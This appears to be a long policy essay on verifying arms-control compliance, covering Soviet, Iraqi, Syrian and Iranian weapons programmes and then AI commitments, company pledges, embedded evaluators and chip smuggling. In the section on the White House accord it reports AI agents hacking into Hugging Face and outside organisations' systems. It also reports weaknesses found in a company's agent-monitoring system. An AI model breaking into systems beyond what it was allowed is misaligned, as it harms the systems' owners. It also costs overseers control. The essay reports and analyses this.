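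In 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention came into force, Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it with an offensive weapons programme. The former deputy head of Biopreparat, an agency within that programme, defected to the United States the same year and is now known as Ken Alibek. The public account is still incomplete, because Russia never opened its main military laboratories to foreign inspectors and later went back to denying that the programme had existed. Much of that account is based on Alibek's claims, some of which other specialists doubt.

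According to Alibek's memoir, the Soviet programme continued partly because he and his colleagues assumed that the United States was cheating as well. President Nixon had ended the American weapons programme in 1969, but without inspections Soviet officials had no reason to believe it. Alibek says he changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them derelict or converted to other uses.

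### Iraq before 1991, a few buildings away from the inspectors

Unlike the Soviet biological programme, Iraq's declared nuclear material was subject to inspection. Iraq ratified the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 1969, and the IAEA checked the declared reactor fuel at Iraq's Tuwaitha research centre about twice a year. Inspectors found the fuel in place every time, including on their last visit before the Gulf War, in November 1990.

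After Israel bombed a reactor at Tuwaitha in June 1981, Iraq began a secret effort to enrich uranium. Some of the work was at Tuwaitha, in buildings that inspectors had no routine right to enter. The inspectors' results were all correct, but they didn't cover the weapons programme and so could not show whether Iraq had one. Roger Richter, an agency inspector, had resigned in 1981 and warned the US Senate of roughly this problem.

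Foreign intelligence agencies did little better. One of Iraq's methods used large magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had given up this technique soon after the Second World War, and analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the air war began in January 1991, but inspectors later identified more than twenty.

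Iraq's defeat exposed the programme about nine years after it began. The Security Council made disclosure a condition of the ceasefire and gave inspectors rights that no ordinary treaty provides. An Iraqi engineer who had defected described the magnets, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed trucks carrying them away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. In September the inspectors seized a large set of documents, and Iraqi troops held the inspectors in a car park for four days to try to get the papers back. The programme was vast, but its magnets had made little more than a kilogram of low-enriched uranium.

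Even with such rights, inspectors worked in Iraq for more than four years before they learned of its crash plan to build a single bomb. Iraq had started the plan after invading Kuwait in August 1990, intending to make the bomb from the inspected fuel between two visits. The inspectors found out in August 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan and Iraq hurriedly released papers that it blamed him for hiding.

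### Syria's declaration and what turned up after 2024

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed roughly 1,400 people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*, and foreign governments helped destroy them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out inspections under the convention, verified the destruction of all 27 production plants Syria declared.

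The destruction of weapons in Syria was real and large, but it left part of the programme untouched. Destroying weapons should be among the hardest signs of compliance to fake, but a state that owns more than it declares can destroy what it declared and keep the rest.

Unlike the Iraqi programme, Syria's violation did not surprise the inspectors. According to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026), inspectors had raised 26 issues with Syria's declaration since 2014 and resolved only seven. In July 2020 the OPCW's council gave Syria 90 days to declare everything it had, and Syria took none of the required steps. In 2021 OPCW members suspended some of Syria's rights. The UN Security Council was divided over Syria throughout, with Russia protecting its ally.

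When Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW had 26 declared locations on its list and information about more than 100 others that might have been involved. By May 2026 its teams had visited more than 20 locations and found traces of chemical warfare agents in buried barrels. That month they also found dozens of undeclared aerial bombs and rockets, including rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026).

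The cache was found more than twelve years after Syria's declaration. *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026) links the find to the new government's promise to help resolve the open questions. In June, Arab News reports, the government added a production plant, two storage sites and the munitions to the declaration, and in August inspectors watched 42 of the bombs being destroyed.

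Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* notes that those 42 bombs were empty. They prove that the declaration was false but do not show how much sarin the old government kept. UN News wrote that the discovery closed a long-standing gap in Syria's accounting. That seems premature, because 19 of the 26 issues were still open.

The new government also has an interest in exposing its predecessor. Russia's delegate complained to the Security Council that the OPCW was assigning blame too quickly. That objection has some merit on the question of who gave which orders, but it is much weaker on the bombs, because international inspectors found those themselves. Problems also remain despite Syria's cooperation. The OPCW reports that 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo after Syria had told it about the site, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

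### Iraq in 2002 and 2003, when suspicion was wrong

Governments that Iraq had already deceived were wary of being deceived again. In November 2002 the Security Council gave Iraq a last chance to disclose its banned weapons. Iraq submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages, in which it said it had none. Inspectors returned and carried out more than 700 inspections in under four months. They found some empty chemical warheads and a type of missile that flew somewhat further than the rules allowed. Iraq began to destroy the missiles. American and British forces invaded on 20 March 2003. A survey team of more than a thousand people then searched the country and found no stockpiles.

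As Coe and Vaynman described, Iraq obstructed inspectors through the 1990s partly to protect Saddam Hussein from assassination or a coup. In the summer of 1991, it had also secretly destroyed much of its chemical and biological stock to avoid admitting how much there had been. No inspector watched, and the Iraqis kept few usable records, so when inspectors later asked about the missing material, Iraq could not prove that it no longer existed.

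Iraq's attempts to comply could also look like concealment. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented the Security Council with an intercepted conversation in which one Iraqi officer told another to remove the words "nerve agents" from radio instructions, which Powell took as evidence of a cover-up. American military historians who studied captured Iraqi records after the war concluded that the regime had been trying to clear out leftovers from old programmes so that inspectors would find nothing to object to. An order to clean up before an inspection is consistent with either explanation, and which one people believe depends mostly on what they already thought.

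Defectors had exposed the real programmes, but they also made this error worse. An Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile biological weapons laboratories that he later admitted he had invented. Hussein Kamel, by contrast, had told inspectors in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed all its weapons after the Gulf War. Western leaders often cited his defection as proof of how much Iraq could hide, but rarely mentioned this claim.

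The nuclear inspectors were right about Iraq. On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme, and that documents about uranium purchases from Niger were forgeries. The agency had spent most of the 1990s mapping Iraq's old programme in detail, so it knew what a new one would need. The governments preparing for war did not accept his conclusion.

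### Why a state might want others to wonder

A state without weapons may hesitate to prove it, despite the apparent benefit, if it has a second enemy that would attack a defenceless country.

Suppose a neighbour would gain 1 by attacking if the state is unarmed and lose 4 if it turns out to have chemical weapons. If *p* is the probability that the neighbour gives to hidden weapons, an attack does not pay as long as

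$$p\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1+4}=20\%$$

A distant power may also invade to remove the weapons. Invading lowers its payoff by 1 and removing real weapons raises it by 2, so it invades only if *p* is above 50 percent. A bluffing state is safe from both the neighbour and the distant power as long as they put *p* between 20 and 50 percent. But if a shock makes the distant power value disarmament at 6 instead of 2, its threshold falls to about 17 percent. Any *p* high enough to deter the neighbour then also provokes the invasion.

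Both before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Iraq appears to have left its weapons capability in doubt to deter Iran. One Iraqi general called the policy "deterrence by doubt". Saddam Hussein told an American interrogator after his capture that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weakness than about the United States.

But Saddam was a prisoner explaining his own downfall, which makes his account less reliable, and other evidence points away from a deliberate bluff. In late 2002 he told his commanders that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, and he ordered officials to cooperate with the inspectors. Drawing on Iraqi records, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the regime was caught in a "cheater's dilemma", in which each honest admission exposed an earlier lie and brought new demands instead of relief, while nervous subordinates hid information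 from their own leaders. Her explanation is more convincing for the last months before the war, because a regime facing invasion had little reason to keep bluffing. The wish to keep Iran uncertain about Iraq's weapons may have mattered more in the 1990s.

### The Additional Protocol and its record

Iraq's hidden programme changed nuclear inspection more than any other case. In 1992 the IAEA's board confirmed that the agency should check whether declarations were complete as well as correct, and that it could request special inspections of suspicious sites. The agency requested one in North Korea, where samples suggested that the country had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. In 1993 North Korea refused the inspection and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

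The Additional Protocol of 1997 makes wider access routine, so requesting it no longer implies an accusation. A state that accepts the protocol must tell the agency about its uranium mines, factories that make centrifuge parts, research on the nuclear fuel cycle even if it uses no nuclear material, and the use of every building on a nuclear site. The last requirement would have covered the buildings at Tuwaitha. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site, and can wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The state may still shield commercial or military secrets during a visit.

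More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, and at least one case suggests that it changes what they disclose. South Korea ratified its protocol in February 2004. Within months it admitted that its scientists had enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000 without telling the agency. The government probably disclosed this small experiment only because the new rules made discovery likely.

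Secret nuclear programmes in Libya, Iran and Syria came to light after 1997. None of the three countries had a protocol in force while it was doing the work. These larger cases are harder to interpret because the protocol may deter secret programmes, or governments planning one may avoid the protocol, which would be the screening problem again. Routine inspections discovered none of the three programmes. An Iranian opposition group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, Libya gave up its programme in 2003 during talks with Britain and the United States, and Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007.

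Iran's case also shows what the protocol can do. Iran applied it without ratifying it from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021. In the second period, inspectors used it to visit places Iran had never declared, and found uranium particles there. The investigation led to the agency's assessment of May 2025, which Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* summarises as clear evidence that Iran had broken its obligations at four locations in the past, but no evidence of a secret programme at the time of the assessment.

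Reform went less far elsewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but no government has done so, even against Syria. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would expose secrets without catching violators.

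### What inspectors can no longer establish in Iran

The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025. The same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month.

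The Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended* reports that Iran later let inspectors into nearly all the undamaged facilities but none of the bombed ones. A second American and Israeli campaign, which began on 28 February 2026, ended those visits too. Since then, inspectors have entered only the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

The table compares what the IAEA last knew with what it could say in 2026. Most of the information comes from the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June. The information on the Isfahan plant comes from the agency's November report, which Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes.

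| Subject | Last knowledge | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enriched up to 60% | 440.9 kg on 13 June 2025, all but 8 kg of it verified | Amount, form and location unknown |
| Centrifuges | Access to the workshops until February 2021 | Number unknown |
| Isfahan enrichment plant | Declared in June 2025, never inspected | Location, condition and contents unknown |
| Undeclared sites | Additional Protocol in use until February 2021 | No credible assurance possible |

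The first row matters most. At 60 percent enrichment, 440.9 kg of uranium contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven of the IAEA's significant quantities. The agency should normally check such material every month, but by November 2026 it had not seen any of it for 17 months.

The Isfahan plant is unusual because Iran did declare it. The rules that the IAEA considers binding require a state to submit design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear plant. Iran stopped applying those rules in February 2021 and went back to an older version, which requires the information only about 180 days before nuclear material arrives. It then announced the Isfahan plant, but the agency still does not know exactly where it is. The plant counts as a sign of openness on a list of declared facilities, even though Iran has told inspectors almost nothing about it.

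None of this shows that Iran has diverted material to a weapon. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the agency's November report could not rule out diversion, which means the agency lacked the information to tell. Remote observation has not supplied that information. In February the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran had stored the most enriched uranium. The traffic could mean that Iran was removing material, making repairs or adding protection.

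Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). In a statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, it added that the United States sits on the agency's board, would learn what inspectors found and might use it to choose targets. This is an extreme form of the problem Coe and Vaynman describe, because Iran has already been bombed.

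Fear of air strikes may explain part of Iran's refusal to admit inspectors, but it cannot explain all of it. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol more than four years before the bombing began, and it had left questions about undeclared sites unanswered since 2019. Still, a government would keep inspectors out of the tunnels whether it feared air strikes or was hiding uranium, and the experience of Iraq in 2003 is a reason not to treat refusal as proof of hiding.

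In September 2026 the IAEA board referred Iran to the Security Council, the first such step in 20 years. The vote was 23 to 3 with eight abstentions, according to *IAEA Refers Iran’s Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026) from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran. China and Russia voted against, and both can veto new sanctions.

### Where each case broke down

A remedy for one of these failures would often have done little to fix another. Observers on the factory ships could have exposed Soviet whaling within a season. In Syria, inspectors doubted the declaration from 2014 onwards, but they lacked a Security Council willing to act together. In Iraq in 2003, more time for inspections would have helped only if the governments that wanted war had been prepared to believe the results.

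| Case | Delay before exposure | Scope of the declaration | Access | Analysis | Political response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet whaling | 45 years | Catches falsified | No foreign observers until 1972 | Nobody traced the humpback collapse to its cause | Members delayed the observer scheme for 17 years |
| Soviet biological weapons | 14 years to the first defector, 17 to the admission | None required until 1987, then false | No inspections under the convention | Several experts accepted the meat story | Allies kept the defector's account private |
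| Iraq before 1991 | About 9 years | Weapons work left out | Declared buildings only | Intelligence missed most sites | Little pressure before the Gulf War |
| Syria | More than 12 years, with doubts from 2014 | Plants and munitions left out | Limited by the old government | Sound | Security Council divided |
| Iraq, 2002–2003 | No stockpiles to expose | Broadly true but impossible to prove | Mostly granted | Governments read compliance as concealment | Invasion before inspections had finished |
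| Iran since 2025 | Not known whether there is anything to expose | One plant declared without a known location | Almost none | Too little information to judge | Referral, with sanctions unlikely |

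## Commitments on advanced AI so far, and what shows whether they are kept

Investigators could tell that Syria had broken the Chemical Weapons Convention because its text defined what Syria had to declare and destroy. No treaty sets comparable limits on the development of the most capable AI models. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not restrict how powerful a model may be. As of early December 2026, the measures on advanced AI consisted of political understandings between leaders, company pledges, and export controls on chips.

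Existing commitments and controls on advanced AI differ from a treaty in ways that affect what counts as a breach. An understanding between leaders needs no ratification, creates no legal duty and may not outlast their time in office. A company can rewrite its own pledge at any time. American export controls have the force of law, but China, their main target, never agreed to them. Illegally exporting chips to China therefore violates American law but does not breach any commitment by China.

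### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026). In September they added a communication channel for AI incidents, which Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced in a single sentence. That month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides still had to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

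A government would break the spirit of this arrangement if it knew of a serious incident and did not alert the other. A lack of alerts on the line is weak evidence of whether this has happened. Suppose a country has six serious incidents in a year and reports only three. If each hidden incident has a one-in-three chance of becoming public, there is a 30 percent chance that none does, and the country appears to have reported everything. Nobody has published a definition of an incident, so even if a hidden one became public, the government could say that it had not been serious enough to report.

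Some incidents would be easier to judge. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on what might happen if AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure and the victim could not tell the intrusion from a deliberate attack. The victim would at least know about the intrusion and that no warning had come. As with the blocked exports in Dai's account of trade agreements, the injured party can do the monitoring, whereas an incident that a company contains inside its own data centre has no foreign victim to notice it.

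The November understanding is harder to check. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said in an interview that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The first rule covers every military decision that AI makes, while the second covers only the start of major operations.

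China may not have accepted either version. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. The Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that AI should always remain under human control, but does not mention military decisions. TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

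It is also unclear how much a human would have to do. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. An officer who approves 200 targets in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each, which might satisfy a rule that a human be "involved". To an outside observer, a missile strike that software chose looks the same as one that an officer chose. Evidence of a breach would have to come from command logs, written orders or a witness, so it might emerge only after a defection or a war.

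Building autonomous weapons would not in itself be a breach. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. The plan is compatible with either keeping an officer in charge of every attack or gradually ceasing to do so.

The understanding probably has little depth at present. Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Pentagon policy has required human judgement over the use of force since 2012. But the depth could increase. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Keeping a human involved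 is little trouble in peacetime but might be a serious disadvantage in a fast-moving war, when nobody would be able to check whether a human was still involved.

Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI after the meeting, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. Until the governments define the guardrails, no conduct could violate them.

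### What a score for company pledges measures

Companies have made more detailed promises than governments. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen of them signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, labelling AI-generated images and protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for evidence in documents that each company had released by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

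The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, followed by Anthropic at 80 and Google at 77. Apple scored lowest, at 13 percent, but it had signed a year after the first group. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better, which would be screening. The scores cannot show whether signing changed what any company did.

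Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. Only the lower figure fits its other results, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average cannot exceed 21 percent.

A zero means that the researchers found no published evidence, though the company may still have acted. Suppose two companies guard their weights equally well, but only one describes its precautions in a report. That company could meet all three indicators, while the other, which publishes nothing for fear of helping thieves, would meet none. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that companies control their own scores by deciding what to publish.

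Scores can also be too generous. Companies that make no image or audio models automatically passed the indicators on labelling such content, which helped raise the average for that commitment to 92 percent. Every company met the indicator for having a forum to share information because all belonged to the same government consortium. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms keeps some abuse from being detected.

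The score comes closest to measuring conduct on the seven public reporting indicators, because there the companies had promised to publish. Even so, it shows only that a company released a safety evaluation, not that the evaluation was accurate. The evidence was written by the company being assessed, whereas the torture scores that Hathaway and others used came from outside monitors.

Asking companies directly does not solve this, because they decide what to answer, though a questionnaire can reveal practices they have not published. MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories in 2024 and received answers from six. Wang and colleagues describe the results as largely similar to their own. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, grades companies on safety more broadly and also sends them a questionnaire. In July 2025 its highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic.

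### A dropped promise to pause, and a pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with them. It removed this unilateral pledge when it rewrote its safety policy in February 2026. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while others continued would not have helped anyone.

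Anthropic had written the policy and was free to change it, so an auditor who checked the company against the policy in force could have found it compliant before and after the change. States can leave treaties too, but usually not so easily. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice and a statement of reasons, which gives other members time to respond. A company's pledge needs similar requirements before others can rely on it, and anyone judging the pledge should compare the company's conduct with the original promise as well as the latest one.

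Although Anthropic had dropped the pledge nine months earlier, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that the company would postpone the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January, to strengthen its safeguards. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that smaller research projects would continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic also said it would not use a new model for research on expanding AI capabilities in the first 14 days after training it.

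A commitment to this kind of delay requires a greater sacrifice from a company than a general promise of caution. It is also specific enough that starting the training run in December would breach it. But outsiders do not know when the run would otherwise have begun, or whether a chip shortage or unfinished research would have delayed it anyway. The best evidence would be records of how Anthropic used its chips, which only people with access to its systems could examine.

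### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's preferred term for AI. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It asks each company for four things:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended
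- an internal team that checks these controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

Three of these are mostly organisational. A company can appoint a team, hire an auditor and name a committee without making its models any safer, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the text names no common auditor and sets no single method of testing. The reports go to the company's own board. Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise and that the public be able to verify them, but the accord's commitments are not very precise or easy for the public to verify. For example, it would be hard to contradict a company that described its controls as "robust", the word the accord uses.

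One clause does concern conduct. It says the controls should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The owner of a hacked system may notice the break-in and can complain without the AI company's permission. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside organisations' systems. Another such attack would be good evidence that a signatory's controls had failed, though the company could still say it had implemented them in good faith.

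### Evaluators inside the companies

The accord's third requirement overlaps with Amodei's 12 September proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. Anthropic and OpenAI have since admitted evaluators, which is the closest that AI developers have come to admitting inspectors.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and for SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* covers an exercise by METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, gives the terms for Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers.

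| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Six people with company hardware, office space and internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without approval. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Only what Anthropic approves |
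| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | One researcher each, accompanied on site, with internal code and some staff | A broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not disclose the redactions |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | Two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential details, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

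In every case the company chose its evaluators, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, but it does not always pay them. Anthropic is funding the consulting firm Accenture's work directly, while discussing trials in which nonprofits would use their own money, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they evaluate. Accenture does not appear to meet that standard, because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. An evaluator that takes no fee is in a better position, but it still needs the company's consent to evaluate it again.

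The exercise at OpenAI suggests that evaluators can publish unwelcome findings on these terms. METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's own AI agents. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators had not checked the fixes. Readers of the public summary could not tell what OpenAI had removed from it. Later terms are better on this point, because if METR can announce that Anthropic removed something, readers can at least allow for the gap.

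Some of the secrecy has a legitimate purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they feared findings would leak trade secrets, and the details that reveal a risk may also be useful to a competitor. Coe and Vaynman describe a similar difficulty between armies. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

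Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company, whereas large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Six people could investigate a narrow question well, such as whether a particular training run began before January. But if they looked across the whole company and found no problem, that would be weak evidence that there was none.

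On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it presented as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. He seems right about the published terms, though this was only the first phase and OpenAI may widen them.

If the government tested a company's models, the company would at least not choose its own evaluator. Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. But testing a finished model does not show how the company trained it or uses it internally, which embedded evaluators are supposed to examine.

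### Where the chips say they are, and where they go

Export controls allow a better comparison of declared and actual conduct, because chips are physical objects that someone can look for. Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. A buyer elsewhere may have to sign an end-user statement, which declares who will use the chips and where. The buyer also promises in it not to pass the chips on to anyone the rules exclude, but a false statement is as easy to sign as a true one.

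Some of these declarations were false. In 2025 the businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in Texas to smuggling. American prosecutors said he and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, using paperwork that misdescribed the goods and hid their destination. Workers in the same network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

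Other cases rest on allegations. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to server suppliers about who would receive the equipment. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group set up thousands of non-working replicas to deceive people who came to check. If that is true, an inspector who only counted machines at the declared address would have found nothing missing.

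Nvidia has also faced allegations. KJZZ reports that Jensen Huang resigned as its chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to an affair with a woman who may be a Chinese spy. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that her companies smuggled billions of dollars of Nvidia chips into China and that Nvidia helped stop investigations. Nobody has established these claims in court. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that, before Huang resigned, Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe anyone had compromised national security or company secrets. In May 2025 Huang had said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, which Hsu's guilty plea later contradicted.

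Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled into China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. At roughly $35,000 a chip, the $160 million in the Texas case would buy about 4,600 chips, or 3 percent of that median. Most of the estimate therefore consists of smuggling that no court has examined.

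Estimates of this kind draw on reported deals, resellers' advertisements and trade figures, all of which can mislead. Several resellers may advertise the same shipment, and sales figures may record where a customer is billed rather than where the goods go. In its 2025 financial year, Nvidia billed about 18 percent of its revenue to customers in Singapore but said that less than 2 percent involved shipments there. Multinational companies often pay from one country for goods they use in another, so the difference does not measure smuggling. The estimates could just as easily be too low, since a well-run smuggling operation produces no advertisements and no court case.

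Even a perfect record of every chip's location would not show who is using the chips. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre abroad while the chips stay at their declared address. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict this on 16 November 2026, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. To enforce the new restrictions, officials will need to know who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. Whether the chips themselves could provide some of this evidence is a question for the design of a future treaty.

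### Why governments and companies prefer voluntary steps

The American government's main argument against binding rules is competition. Frudd reports Trump as saying that "whoever wins SI wins", and that he would accept reasonable regulation but not if it destroyed trillions of dollars of value. Bessent has argued that developers should answer for what their systems do and can slow down whenever they want. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

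Voluntary commitments have practical advantages. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, companies can try different methods and concentrate on aims other than avoiding legal trouble, and the same commitments can apply in countries with different laws. They can also start at once. Anthropic gave METR access about a month after Amodei proposed the idea, while a law requiring that access might have taken years. The White House accord leaves open the possibility that governments will later turn its measures into law, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*.

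Critics reply that a company can sign, do nothing and face no penalty, while the public believes it has acted. Amodei is now among those who want more than voluntary steps. In his November essay, he argued that only a law could ensure widespread compliance, and proposed mandatory audits by government agencies or licensed organisations. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to go further by pausing advanced AI development.

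Kaplan's reason for dropping the pause pledge supports the case for binding rules. If a company would pause as long as its rivals did too, a rule requiring all of them to pause would let it do what it says it wants to do. The same reasoning applies to countries, which is why American officials who fear losing to China resist limits China has not accepted.

When a leading AI company asks for regulation, opponents suspect that it wants to burden its competitors. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of running "a sophisticated strategy of regulatory capture based on fear-mongering", in UA.News's rendering. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees. He argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and mostly out of sight, whereas the argument over AI is public. Both could be partly right, since a rule that benefits Anthropic might also make AI safer.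 Whether it does would depend on what the rule requires and who checks compliance.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, answered Amodei's essay within hours. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass humans, with the industry raising those limits as safety methods improve. UA.News notes that they did not explain what role governments would have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

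## Verifying a treaty on advanced AI

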